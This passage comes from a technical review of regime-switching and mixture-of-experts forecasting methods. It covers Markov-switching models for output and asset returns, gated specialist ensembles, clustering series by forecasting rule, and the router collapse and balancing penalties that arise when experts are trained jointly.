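| Interest rate | 34.4 | 51.9 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| GDP growth | −31.4 | −28.9 | −28.2 | −27.6 |
| Inflation | −20.4 | −23.3 | −16.1 | −19.5 |
| Bike rentals | 93.2 | 123.1 | 125.8 | 137.8 |

For interest rates and GDP growth, local weights made little difference. For inflation, the global pool did worse than equal weights because it relied almost entirely on the model with the best overall record. The local pools gave more weight to another model, an ensemble of decision trees, in conditions that suited it. Weights based on local accuracy gained 7.2 points over the global pool across 37 quarters, so the typical density given to the actual outcome was about 21% higher. This gain is useful, but 37 quarters is a small sample.

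In these comparisons, the gates had information that the models lacked. The gate for bike rentals used a marker for Thanksgiving and Christmas that none of the three models had, and the macroeconomic gate used a survey of purchasing managers that was unavailable to the four models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra variable, which a global model could perhaps have used directly. The models also weren't specialists in the strict sense, because each learned from all the data. Oelrich and colleagues point out that this can make a model less accurate in particular conditions that it would otherwise predict well, and that changing the weights can only partly correct the problem.

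### Choosing a model for each product

In a large collection of series, a gate can use the features of each series to decide which kind of model suits it. *FAME* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 5,000 vending machines in China, forecasting the daily sales of each product in each machine over 14 days. The ten candidate models differed in method, ranging from seasonal ARIMA to neural networks, but none was trained only on the products that suit it, so the study tests the gate more than it tests specialized training.

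For each series, the gate receives features such as the length of its history, the share of days without sales, its volatility and seasonality, and the type of product. Li and colleagues trained the gate on a validation period. They set its target probabilities from each candidate's error in that period, so several candidates could count as suitable for the same product. At forecast time, the gate runs only the top one or two candidates.

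| Method | Models run per series | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single model | 1 | 1.579 |
| Equal-weight average | 10 | 1.566 |
| Cluster the series, then forecast | 1 | 1.523 |
| Learned weights on all models | 10 | 1.438 |
| FAME, top model only | 1 | 1.421 |
| FAME, up to two models | 1.92 | 1.384 |
| Model selected on validation data | 1 | 1.326 |

The best single model was LightGBM, a global model made of boosted decision trees. Plain averaging improved on it by only 0.8%, so averaging alone can't explain the gate's gains of 10.0% with one model and 12.4% with two. Learned weights on all ten models did worse than either and cost almost seven times as much to run as the two-model version. In a pool like this, a small weight on a very poor model may do more harm than good.

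The gate's first choice matched the model selected on validation data only 51% of the time. Such a gate would be useless in the two-regime series, but here it achieved 62% of the improvement from the best single model to the validation-selected reference, presumably because the second-best model for a product is often nearly as good as the best. LightGBM was also the best candidate in six of the twelve product groups examined, so choosing it by mistake would often do little harm.

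Li and colleagues treat the validation-selected reference as a benchmark for the gate. As described, however, the reference uses only validation results, so forecasters could apparently use it directly for products with enough history and get a lower error than FAME. The learned gate would then be most valuable for new products, whose features are known before their models have a track record.

The ranking changed slightly on two public retail data sets, M5 and Favorita, where weighting all the models beat selecting just one. On M5, total absolute error as a share of total sales was 25.9% for the best single model, 23.9% for FAME with one model, 23.7% for learned weights on all models and 23.4% for FAME with two. The order was the same on Favorita. The differences between the gates were much smaller than their advantage over a single model. Adding Chronos, a pretrained global forecaster,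 to the pool reduced the two-model error on M5 to 23.0%, although the gate used it for only 8.6% of the series.

### The same forecasts with different weights

The clearest test of a gate keeps the forecasts fixed and changes only whether the weights may differ between regimes. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, ran such a test on 4,974 yes-or-no questions about future events. Each question already had a probability from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model, and four language models supplied more. The regime was the source of the existing probability, and there were nine sources. Since the source is always known, this gate never misidentifies the regime.

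For one existing forecast $g$ and one language model's forecast $f$, the combined forecast is $g + \lambda(f-g)$. Let $\lambda_k$ be the best weight in regime $k$, $\lambda_G$ the best single weight for all regimes, $\pi_k$ the regime's share of the questions and $A_k$ its average squared disagreement between the two forecasts. The reduction in expected squared error from using separate weights is then

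$$\sum_k \pi_k\,A_k\,(\lambda_k-\lambda_G)^2$$

The formula has the same form as the specialization gap. Separate weights don't reduce the error if the best weight is the same in each regime or if the two forecasts always agree. The formula also shows why the gain is usually small. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, and the best weight is 0 in one regime and 0.2 in an equally common one, separate weights reduce the error by only $0.04 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0004$.

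The measured gain was of a similar order. The average squared error was 0.07428 with one set of weights for all sources and 0.07319 with separate weights. The difference was 0.00109 (95% confidence interval 0.00033 to 0.00186), or about 1.5%. Tiwari and colleagues had set 0.001 as the smallest gain of practical interest, so the interval includes gains too small to matter. The existing forecasts alone, corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence, had an error of 0.07573. Separate weights therefore account for about 43% of the total improvement, and the rest comes from combining the forecasts with a single set of weights.

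Even when the regime is identified correctly, the weights have to be estimated, and some sources had fewer than 100 questions. The researchers therefore moved each source's weights towards the global ones. For a source with $n$ resolved questions, the source's own estimate gets a share of $n/(n+50)$ and the global estimate gets the rest, so the two count equally at 50 questions. At 1,900 questions, about as many as the prediction market Polymarket supplied, the source's own estimate counts for 97%.

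Dividing the questions more finely barely reduced the error. The nine sets of weights had an error of 0.07319, compared with 0.07316 for local prediction pools on the same questions and 0.07302 for a boosted-tree gate with more information about each question. Neither improvement was significant.

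## Regime-switching models in economics and finance

Economists have compared regime-switching models with single linear equations since the early 1990s. The switching models often fit past data better without forecasting better, which is the puzzle Krolzig described. *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models* (Boot and Pick, 2016) cites examples for exchange rates, US output, unemployment and house prices.

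Hindsight explains some of this contrast, since a chart of past recessions can use smoothed probabilities, which forecasters don't have at the time. The extra parameters explain more of it, especially when the record contains few recessions. But even with the right type of model, a researcher should expect only a modest improvement.

### When the correct model loses to a random walk

Dacco and Satchell (1999) gave an early explanation in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?*, using a model in which a currency tends to rise in one regime and fall in the other. They showed that forecasts from the true switching model can have a higher mean squared error than both a random walk, which forecasts no change, and a random walk with drift, which forecasts the average past change. Misjudging the coming regime slightly more often can erase the whole advantage of knowing the correct model,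 as they illustrated with the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar.

The 75% threshold for hard selection applies here too. If the two regimes are equally common, a forecaster who picks one and is wrong more than 25% of the time does worse than the random walk with drift.

That allowance has to cover future regime changes. If each regime continues into the next month with probability 0.9, a forecaster who knows today's regime and assumes it will last is wrong 10% of the time one month ahead, 24% three months ahead and 30% four months ahead. From the fourth month on, the random walk is more accurate, even though the forecaster has the right model and parameters and knows the current regime.

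Soft weighting with correct probabilities would avoid this loss, but in practice forecasters have to estimate the probabilities, so some error is unavoidable.

### How much a switching model can gain

Krolzig derived a formula that separates the regimes' contribution from the rest of the forecast. Suppose growth equals the current regime's mean plus a deviation, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the deviation carries over into the next quarter. Let $\rho = p_{11}+p_{22}-1$ measure how persistent the regimes are. With two regimes, the best forecast $h$ quarters ahead is

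$$\hat y_{t+h} = \mu + \alpha^h (y_t-\mu) + (\mu_1-\mu_2)\,(\rho^h-\alpha^h)\,(\xi_t-\pi)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the regimes' means, $\xi_t$ is today's probability of regime 1 and $\pi$ is its long-run share. The first two terms are an ordinary linear forecast, and the last is the correction for the regime.

The correction disappears when $\rho = \alpha$, even if the regimes last for years and the forecaster knows the current one. A departure from average growth then fades at the same rate whether a regime or an ordinary shock caused it, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the cause.

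The correction is also much larger in the rarer regime. In the earlier growth example, expansions and recessions had means of 1% and −1%, recessions filled 20% of quarters, $\rho$ was 0.75 and $\alpha$ was zero. Knowing the current regime moves next quarter's forecast away from the long-run average by 0.3 percentage points in an expansion and 1.2 in a recession. The squared adjustment is therefore 16 times as large in a recession, so a test period with few recessions offers little gain. A fitted linear equation also captures some of the gain, because its lags pick up part of the regimes' persistence.

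Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, measured the forecasting gain of a switching model over a linear autoregression on data simulated from switching processes. They used parameters close to Hamilton's estimates for US output, with regime levels of 1 and −1. They varied the noise, the persistence of the second regime, and whether the series moved to its new level at once or gradually. In some versions the size of the noise also differed between regimes. For each setting they simulated 2,000 series of 200 observations, fitted both models, and forecast up to eight steps ahead over the last 40 observations, re-estimating the models at every step.

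One step ahead, the switching model's mean absolute error was 4–12% lower than the linear model's, and its root-mean-square error was 2–7% lower. Four steps ahead, the largest reductions were 4% in mean absolute error and 2% in root-mean-square error. Eight steps ahead, the two models' errors were practically the same.

Gains of this size are also hard to detect. A standard test of equal accuracy showed that the switching model's one-step-ahead forecasts were significantly better in only 31% of the trials on average, and a more powerful version showed this in 61%. Many researchers with the right model and 40 forecasts would therefore report no significant improvement.

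Bessec and Bouabdallah then divided the switching model's forecast error into four parts:

- random shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew all the regimes and parameters;
- unforeseen future changes of regime;
- mistakes by the filter about past and current regimes;
- errors in the estimated parameters.

Random shocks were the largest source of forecast error one step ahead. At longer horizons, the largest source was uncertainty about future regimes, which accounted for 40–65% of the error. Parameter errors contributed a steady 10–15%, and filter errors were negligible.

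The dominant effect of future regime changes explains why a switching model gains little, but not why it would lose to a linear model, which can't predict those changes either. A loss needs another cause, such as badly estimated parameters or a change in the economy after the estimation period. The filter could also identify the current regime easily in these simulations, because the regimes were nearly three or more standard deviations of noise apart. In Boot and Pick's estimates for US output, neighbouring regimes are only about two standard deviations apart, so mistakes about the current regime probably matter more there.

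Krolzig simulated data from Hamilton's switching model of US output and forecast it one quarter ahead. The forecast errors had a standard deviation of 0.98 when the forecaster knew the true model, 1.01 for estimated switching models and 1.03 for linear ones. Estimation error therefore removed much of the switching model's already small advantage over linear models. Twelve quarters ahead, the estimated switching and linear models were equally accurate, both with an error standard deviation of 1.07.

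### Better weights when regimes are uncertain

The standard forecast from a switching model estimates each regime's mean from all past observations, weighting each by the probability that it came from that regime. It then averages the means using the predicted regime probabilities for the next period. This forecast is a weighted average of past observations, so Boot and Pick tried to improve on it by looking for the weights that minimize expected squared error.

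If the forecaster knows every past regime and the next one, the best forecast puts a little weight on observations from the other regimes, for the same reason that shrinkage helps specialists with short records. The benefit is smaller when the regimes' means are further apart. With 50 observations, only five of them from the regime to be forecast, the best weights reduce the expected error by 15% if the regimes have the same mean, but by less than 1% if their means are two standard deviations apart.

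Uncertainty about the past regimes reverses the advice. Suppose two equally common regimes have means of 1 and −1, and experts label each past quarter "probably high" or "probably low" and are right 80% of the time. Quarters labelled "probably high" then average 0.6, and the others average −0.6. To estimate the high regime's mean, the standard method gives the first group a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2, which yields 0.36 instead of 1. Its estimate for the low regime is −0.36 instead of −1. If the next quarter has an 80% chance of being high, the standard forecast is $0.8 \times 0.36 - 0.2 \times 0.36$, or about 0.22. The best forecast is 0.6, the average of past quarters with the same label.

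The standard method has allowed for the uncertainty twice, first when estimating the means and again when combining them. If the noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1.79 instead of 1.64, and a longer record doesn't remove the difference. When every past observation is equally uncertain, Boot and Pick's weights for a long record are approximately

$$w_t = \frac{1}{T}\left[1+\frac{(\xi_{T+1}-\bar\xi)(\xi_t-\bar\xi)}{\bar\xi(1-\bar\xi)-s^2}\right]$$

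Here $T$ is the number of observations, $\xi_t$ is the probability of one of the regimes at time $t$, $\bar\xi$ is its average, and $s^2 = \xi_t(1-\xi_t)$ measures uncertainty about the regime. The standard weights leave out $s^2$. Including it in the example raises the denominator from 0.09 to 0.25, which pulls the weights towards equality and the forecast towards the overall mean.

The derivation takes the probabilities as given, whereas a switching model estimates them from the same data as the means. Boot and Pick therefore also simulated 10,000 series of 200 observations with estimated probabilities. With two regimes whose means were one standard deviation apart, the new weights increased the squared error by up to 1%. At two standard deviations, they made almost no difference when the regimes were easy to date and reduced the error by 6% when the dating was most uncertain. At three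 standard deviations, they reduced it by 0.1% when the regimes were easy to date and by 15.5% when the dating was most uncertain. The method thus works best when regimes are far apart but hard to date, which doesn't happen often because distance normally makes regimes easier to recognise.

### US output

Boot and Pick tested their weights on 124 one-quarter forecasts of quarterly growth in US gross national product, from the second quarter of 1983 to the first quarter of 2014. For every quarter they re-estimated a range of switching models and used the one with the best forecasting record up to then, which was always a model with three regimes and one lag. They chose the linear benchmark in the same way from a model with only a mean and autoregressions with up to four lags.

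The table shows each switching forecast's mean squared error relative to the linear model's. Negative figures mean the switching forecast was more accurate. The new weights come from the version that also estimates how regimes at different dates are related.

| Period | Linear model's error | Standard weights | New weights | Average probability of the middle regime |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1983–1993 | 0.265 | −15% | −24% | 0.65 |
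| 1993–2003 | 0.280 | +9% | +8% | 0.83 |
| 2003–2014 | 0.540 | +2% | −1% | 0.84 |
| All 124 quarters | 0.368 | 0% | −4% | |

Over the full period, the new weights reduced the error by a statistically significant 4.1% compared with the standard weights. Their advantage over the linear model was almost the same size, but it wasn't significant, even when Boot and Pick varied the starting date of the test.

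The last column contains their explanation for the uneven results. When the economy is in the middle regime, observations from the high-growth regime pull a simple average up and those from the low-growth regime pull it down. If the two pulls cancel, the best forecast weights all past observations equally, as a linear model in effect does. A long run of ordinary quarters can then make a switching model look useless, even though it would help once growth became unusually high or low.

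The pattern in the table fits this account, but three periods are little evidence. The new weights gained only 1% in the last period, even though it includes the severe recession of 2008–2009, so a recession in the test period evidently doesn't guarantee a clear advantage.

Krolzig had reported a similar split. He estimated Hamilton's two-regime model on data up to 1984 and tested it on data from the first quarter of 1985 to the second quarter of 1996, which gave 46 one-quarter forecasts and slightly fewer at horizons of up to two years. A linear autoregression was slightly more accurate overall. Because the switching model had been more accurate at short horizons in his simulation, Krolzig suspected that the economy had changed. In a later model of output and employment, one regime captured the fast growth that used to follow recessions, and it did not appear again after 1985. An ensemble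 may still give weight to a specialist for a regime that no longer occurs.

Krolzig then added a third regime and concentrated on the 1990–91 recession, where his theory predicted the largest gain. The three-regime model followed output much more closely than a linear model from several starting dates around the recession. He showed this in charts without error figures, and all the starting dates were around the same recession, so the result is a single favourable case. Researchers had also introduced the third regime because the two-regime model described later data poorly.

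### Stock and bond returns

Returns are harder to forecast than output, and their past average is a strong benchmark. The largest reported gain comes from *Does the Macroeconomy Predict U.K. Asset Returns in a Nonlinear Fashion?* (Guidolin, Hyde and colleagues, 2010), which compared 25 models of monthly UK stock and bond returns. Most of the models used economic variables such as inflation, interest rates and oil prices. The test period ran from February 1995 to January 2007, with the models re-estimated every month.

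In one-month-ahead forecasts of returns, a two-regime Markov-switching model had a root-mean-square error of 3.38 percentage points for stocks, compared with 4.02 for a constant average return. For bonds, the errors were 1.01 and 1.23. The switching model's mean squared error was therefore 29% lower for stocks and 32% lower for bonds. A linear model with the same economic variables did no better than the constant average. Allowing for regimes was not enough on its own, since threshold models and models that move gradually between regimes rarely beat linear ones by a significant margin.

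These gains are large enough to warrant caution. The switching model predicted the direction of the stock market correctly in 76% of months, compared with 65% for a forecaster who always predicted a rise. Its advantage was at least as large for returns a year ahead as for the next month, although knowing the current regime normally helps less at longer horizons. Its lead over its closest rival was largest in 2003–2007, a mostly calm period, so the gain did not depend on turbulent markets. A replication would have to check that no later returns had influenced the regime probabilities.

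For US stocks, the gains are much smaller. In *Out-of-Sample Predictability of the Equity Risk Premium*, de Almeida, Fuertes and Hotta (2025) forecast the S&P 500's equity premium, its return above that on Treasury bills, one month ahead from January 1966 to December 2017. They averaged the forecasts of many small regressions, each using one to three of 12 economic variables. In their two-state version, the coefficients change when enough of 14 technical indicators, which track trends in prices and trading volume, point the same way. The forecaster can therefore observe the state rather than infer it.

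The table gives results for the versions with three variables and for some of the rivals. The first three columns show the percentage reduction in mean squared error compared with using the average past return as the forecast. The last column shows the annual fee, as a percentage of wealth, that a moderately cautious investor would pay to use the forecast instead of that average.

| Forecast | All months | Expansions | Recessions | Value to investor |
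|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear regressions | 1.72 | 0.88 | 3.59 | 2.64 |
| Two-state regressions | 2.00 | 0.53 | 5.25 | 3.32 |
| Markov-switching regressions | 0.69 | −0.86 | 4.09 | 2.62 |
| Linear model with a summary of all 26 variables | 1.21 | −2.94 | 10.36 | 3.50 |
| Random forest, most accurate version | 0.95 | 0.22 | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Boosted trees, one of six versions | −8.80 | −9.60 | −7.03 | 1.84 |

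The two-state regressions were the most accurate over the full period, but they beat the linear ones by only 0.28 percentage points. All of that advantage came from recessions, and the linear regressions were more accurate in expansions, which made up most of the period. The Markov-switching regressions showed the same pattern more strongly, with a useful gain in recessions and a loss in expansions.

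Part of the two-state advantage may also come from the technical indicators, which the ordinary linear regressions didn't use. The linear model in the fourth row did use them, condensed with the economic variables into three summary series. It was less accurate over the full period but did best in recessions. From 2000 onwards it was also the most accurate overall, with a reduction of 1.72%, compared with 1.54% for the best two-state version and 1.36% for the best Markov-switching one. The ranking depends on the test period, and choosing each method's best version after seeing the results favours methods with many versions.

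An observable state can be useful without matching the official business cycle. The state changed in 5.7–12.5% of months, depending on how many indicators had to agree, while the official dating changed in only 2.6%. But the official dates come many months late, so a forecaster couldn't have used them.

### Accuracy and profit

In the last row of the table, the boosted trees had a squared error almost 9% higher than a forecast equal to the average past return, yet an investor would have paid 1.84% a year to use them. This can happen because an investment decision depends on whether returns will be high or low relative to the alternative, while squared error also penalises forecasts that get the direction right but exaggerate the size.

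Suppose the expected return is 0.5% in some months and −0.5% in others, and a model forecasts 2% for the former and −2% for the latter. Its forecasts miss the expected return by 1.5 points, which adds 2.25 to the mean squared error, while a constant forecast of zero adds only 0.25. An investor who bought only when the model forecast a gain would still do well. Dacco and Satchell concluded from their results that mean squared error was the wrong way to judge nonlinear forecasts.

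*Linear and Nonlinear Predictability in Investment Style Factors* (Chincoli and Guidolin, 2017) found the same divergence in five US portfolios. One held the whole market, and the others bet on small companies, cheap companies, recent winners and stocks with stable prices, against their opposites. The study forecast monthly returns from 1980 to 2012 at horizons of one, three and twelve months using eight models, with a constant average return as the benchmark. The Markov-switching models had the best overall accuracy, but their lead over the benchmark was not statistically significant at any horizon.

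Even so, simple strategies based on the switching forecasts outperformed the same strategies based on average past returns. One aimed for the highest return, and the other divided the money equally among portfolios whose forecast return was not negative. This held for three levels of trading costs and several holding periods. However, Chincoli and Guidolin chose the number of regimes and lags using the full record from 1929 to 2012, so the test period influenced the models' design, though not the monthly estimates.

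A strategy's profit is also a noisy measure. It depends on the investor's rules, the costs and a few months with large returns, and a test of many strategies will find some that did well by luck. The equity-premium study's measure of value to investors doesn't deduct trading costs. Profit can show that a forecast was useful for a particular decision, but it doesn't establish that regime-specific models predict returns more accurately.

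### Volatility and risk

As the theory predicts, regimes that differ mainly in volatility add little to a forecast of the mean. When Guidolin and colleagues let the size of the noise differ between regimes, the error of their one-month-ahead forecasts for UK stocks rose from 3.38 to 3.54 percentage points, and the error for bonds hardly changed. Regime-switching models are more promising for forecasting risk. Krolzig found that the errors of his simulated forecasts were clearly not bell-shaped, so a linear model with normal noise described the range of outcomes poorly even when its central forecast was almost as good as the regime-switching model's.

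Banks often express risk as the loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. Suppose daily returns have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1% in calm markets and 3% in turbulent ones, and that markets are calm 80% of the time. The correct limit is then a loss of 2.3% on calm days and 7.0% on turbulent days. A forecaster who ignores the regimes would set it at 4.9%. Losses would exceed this limit on 1% of days overall, as intended, but on 5% of turbulent days and almost never on calm ones.

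Switching models have to improve on single-regime GARCH models, whose volatility forecasts already adapt to recent price swings. A Markov-switching GARCH model also lets the equation change with the market's regime, so its forecasts can adjust faster when the regime changes. Ardia, Bluteau and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting risk with Markov-switching GARCH models*, compared the two types on a large collection of financial series. For share returns over one day, one week and ten days, the switching models forecast extreme losses more accurately than the single-regime models. Allowing for uncertainty about the parameters also improved these forecasts, with or without switching.

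## How specialists are formed, and why specialization can fail

A Markov-switching model estimates its regimes' equations and its gate together, and it usually has only two or three regimes. A forecaster who has thousands of series or trains neural networks has to decide which data each specialist should learn from. Specialization can fail here even if the gate makes no mistakes, because the groups may not differ in how the past predicts the future, or most of the specialists may never learn anything distinctive.

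### Four ways to divide the data

The simplest way to form specialists is to split the data by known labels. Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, trained a separate global model for each of the six categories of monthly series in the M3 competition, such as industry and finance. Bron and Zijlstra (1998), in *The Gated Experts Network and Time Series Prediction*, describe an electricity forecaster, used by 32 North American utilities, that had 24 small neural networks, one for each hour of the day. Because holiday data were so sparse, it had no holiday specialist and treated holidays as Saturdays or Sundays.

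When series have no labels, a forecaster can calculate features of each one, such as its mean, variance and trend, and use a clustering algorithm to group series with similar features. Some methods compare the shapes of the raw series instead.

Grouping by forecasting rule ignores how the series look. Two series belong together if the same fitted equation predicts both well.

The remaining approach forms groups during training by having several models compete for the data. Each case goes mainly to the models that forecast it best, which then get better at forecasting it. A case can be a whole series or a single observation, so the competition can find changing states as well as lasting types.

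### When similar series need different rules

Clustering series on mean and variance can group series that need opposite forecasting rules. Suppose there are three series in which each value is a multiple of the previous one plus noise. Series A has a multiplier of 0.8 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. B has the same noise but a multiplier of −0.8, and C has A's multiplier but noise with a standard deviation of 10. A and C need the same forecasting rule, and B needs the opposite one. But A and B both have a variance of 2.78, and C has a variance of 278, so the clustering puts A with B.

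Adding autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbouring values, would reveal the difference. But Godahewa and colleagues used 15 features, and with that many, the ones that don't affect the forecast can outweigh an informative one. Smyl (2017) raised the same concern in *Ensemble of Specialized Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, noting that a standard similarity measure may have little to do with forecasting performance.

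López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2023) cluster series directly by forecasting rule in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*. Their algorithm divides the series into groups at random and fits one global model to each. It then moves every series to the group whose model forecasts it with the lowest error, refits the models, and repeats until the models stop changing.

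They tested it on artificial series, each generated by one of three linear rules that used the last four values. The table shows how well three methods recovered the true groups with 20 series per rule. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match.

| Length of each series | Clustering by forecast error | Clustering separately fitted equations | Clustering by features |
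|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.556 | 0.029 | 0.092 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.331 | 0.216 |
| 100 | 0.961 | 0.743 | 0.334 |
| 400 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0.732 |

Estimation error spoils the separately fitted equations when the series are short. With 400 observations they catch up, but the features still lag behind.

These simulations gave the algorithm the correct number of groups and lags. A more flexible model usually leads to fewer groups, because it can cover several rules. A very flexible model can also fit its training series perfectly, so its training error no longer shows where a series belongs. Holding back data for the reassignment step avoids this but leaves less for fitting. On harder series with 12 lags and 100 observations, it lowered the score from 0.979 to 0.831.

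López-Oriona and colleagues also applied the method to 363 days of hourly pedestrian counts from a street in Melbourne. With two groups and ten lags, it mostly separated business days from weekends (score 0.764) without using the calendar. The two linear models forecast the last five hours of each day with a mean absolute error of 370 pedestrians, compared with 535 for one linear model. But this example had no matched control, and a single model with a weekend marker might have achieved much of the gain.

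### Smyl's ensemble of specialists

Smyl's method lets neural networks compete for whole series. The networks have the same design and inputs, so only their training data make them specialists. Godahewa and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Give each network a random half of the series.
2. Train each network on its own series.
3. Use every network to forecast a validation period for every series, and rank the networks on each series by their errors.
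4. Reassign each series to its two best networks.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the average validation error starts to grow.
6. Forecast each series with the average of its two best networks.

A network that happens to do well on a series trains on it again, which reinforces small initial differences. Smyl used seven networks on the 1,428 monthly M3 series. Each network starts with half of the series (714), but after the first reassignment the average falls to 408 because each series is assigned to two networks. This overlap gives each specialist, on average, twice as much data as a strict division would. But the procedure doesn't guarantee every network a share, so a few could end up with nearly all the series.

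Smyl's 2017 version ranked the networks by their errors on the training part of each series and used validation error only to decide when to stop. Ranking on validation data is safer when networks can memorise their training series.

The table gives Smyl's errors on the last 18 months of each series, as a percentage of the average of forecast and outcome (the symmetric percentage error).

| Forecast | Specialized networks | Ordinary networks |
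|---|---:|---:|
| Best single network for each series, chosen with hindsight | 11.46 | 13.47 |
| Weighted average | 13.99 | 14.35 |

With a perfect choice of network, the specialized networks' error would have been 2.01 points lower than that of the ordinary networks, but the actual averages differed by only 0.36. Some of the 2.01-point advantage was never achievable, because choosing with hindsight benefits from any difference between forecasts, including differences due to chance. The errors are probably also slightly too low, since the same 18 months determined when training stopped.

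Smyl tried training another network to combine the forecasts. In three separate attempts, the network took the forecasts as inputs, chose one of them, or set their weights. None of these worked, but simple rules based on past errors did. The ensemble of specialists was slightly more accurate than exponential smoothing, which had an error of 14.15, and slightly less accurate than Theta, the competition's best method, which had an error of 13.89. Smyl later used the ensemble in the method that won the M4 competition.

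### Training the experts and the gate together

In a jointly trained mixture of experts, the gate learns at the same time as the experts, and every training case can affect all of them. The amount each expert learns from a case depends on its responsibility, which is the probability that this expert's regime produced the case, judged after seeing the outcome. Let $g_j$ be the gate's weight on expert $j$, $e_j$ the expert's forecast error and $\sigma_j^2$ its noise variance. If the noise is normal, the responsibility is

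$$h_j = \frac{g_j\,\sigma_j^{-1}\exp\!\big(-e_j^2/2\sigma_j^2\big)}{\sum_l g_l\,\sigma_l^{-1}\exp\!\big(-e_l^2/2\sigma_l^2\big)}$$

This is the same calculation as the Markov filter's update, except that the gate's weight replaces the probability carried forward from the previous period. It uses the outcome, so it can be done only during training. A new forecast must use the gate's weights.

Suppose two experts have equal gate weights and variances of 1, and their errors on a case are 0.5 and 1.5. The exponentials are 0.882 and 0.325, so the responsibilities are $0.882/1.207 = 0.73$ and $0.27$. Training then makes three adjustments:

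- Each expert's forecast moves towards the outcome with a strength of $h_j e_j/\sigma_j^2$, here 0.37 for the better expert and 0.40 for the worse one, whose error is three times as large.
- The gate's scores change in proportion to $h_j - g_j$, here +0.23 and −0.23, so similar inputs will favour the better expert in future.
- Each expert's variance becomes the average of its squared errors over all training cases, weighted by its responsibility for each.

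The process then repeats with the new responsibilities. This alternation is called expectation–maximisation.

Weigend, Mangeas and Srivastava (1995), in *Nonlinear gated experts for time series*, were early to apply this approach to forecasting. Their gate and experts were all nonlinear neural networks, and each expert estimated its own noise level. Separate noise levels help the gate find regimes that differ mainly in volatility. For example, if two experts have equal gate weights and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the noisier expert gets 95% of the responsibility when both miss by 3, but the quieter one gets 73% when both miss by 0.5.

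A companion article, *Time series analysis and prediction using gated experts*, tested the method on the light intensity of a chaotic laser, daily electricity demand in France, and an artificial series that switched at random between two processes. The gate correctly identified the regimes, and the mixture overfitted less than single networks did. The article attributes the reduced overfitting to the experts' separate noise levels, since an expert for a noisy regime reacts less to each error.

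In experiments with gated experts, Bron and Zijlstra found that the gate made plausible divisions, but not always the expected ones, and that the result depended on the networks' random starting weights. One application was predicting the ammonia concentration in waste water, where an earlier single network had predicted at most 25% of values to within 10%, against a goal of 95%.

### Router collapse and undertrained experts

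The feedback that creates specialists can also eliminate them. Suppose the errors in the example stay at 0.5 and 1.5, and in each round the gate uses the previous round's responsibilities as its weights.

| Round | Gate weight on better expert | Its responsibility | Correction to better expert | Correction to worse expert |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
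| 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

By the third round, the worse expert's correction has fallen by more than 80%, although its error is as large as before. This is useful if the better expert really suits these inputs and the other suits different ones. But if one expert starts slightly ahead on everything, it gets most of the training in every regime and its lead grows. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes the result, router collapse, in which a few experts handle almost all cases and the rest remain undertrained.

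Many modern mixtures don't use responsibilities. They simply minimise the error of the combined forecast $\hat y$, which creates another problem. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Fast Training of Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Forecasting via Expert Loss Integration*, give the training signal for expert $j$ as

$$\nabla_{\theta_j} L = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y}\,\frac{\partial \hat y_j}{\partial \theta_j}$$

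where $\theta_j$ are the expert's parameters, $\hat y_j$ is its forecast and $w_j$ its gate weight. An expert with a weight of 0.02 gets a signal 40 times weaker than one with a weight of 0.8, so it may stay close to its random starting point.

The middle factor, the combined forecast's error, is the same for every expert. If the outcome is 10 and two equally weighted experts forecast 10.5 and 8.5, the combined forecast is 9.5. Training therefore pushes both forecasts up, even though the first is already too high. With responsibilities, each expert would move towards 10. Experts that start out similar and have similar weights get similar signals, so this loss does not force them to become different.

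A common remedy is a penalty for uneven use. With $M$ experts, one widely used version is $M\sum_i f_i P_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of cases sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is its average gate weight. With four experts, the penalty is 1 when they share the cases equally and 4 when one expert gets every case. *MoHETS* (2026), a long-term forecaster, uses this kind of penalty to stop the gate from sending nearly all the data to its stronger experts. Other systems add random noise to the gate's scores so that underused experts are sometimes chosen, or raise those experts' scores directly.

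But equal use is a poor target when regimes are not equally common. In the electricity example, only 4% of days are holidays, so a perfectly balanced gate with two experts would send half of all days to the holiday expert, and most of those would be working days. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) proves that a common balancing penalty is lowest when average gate weights are equal, and concludes that the penalty hinders specialization. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that stronger balancing can harm the main task. El Mahtout and Ziel cite a comparison by Yemets and colleagues in which balancing penalties taken from language models sometimes made forecasts worse.

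### A separate loss for each expert

El Mahtout and Ziel's own remedy, EliMoE, trains each expert on its own forecast errors as well as the combined one. The total loss is

$$L = \gamma\,L_{\text{combined}} + (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{experts}}$$

where the second term averages the experts' individual losses. It doesn't depend on the gate, so an expert with a tiny weight still gets a full training signal. The main version sets $\gamma = 0.5$ and has four experts, one linear model and three small neural networks.

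If each expert were trained on its own loss over the same data, every expert would become a generalist. EliMoE therefore calculates these losses over different periods. The linear model and the first network use the whole training record, the second network uses the latest two-thirds, and the third uses the latest third. The experts thus specialize in longer or shorter histories. The scheme does not assign them to recurring regimes, such as holidays or recessions.

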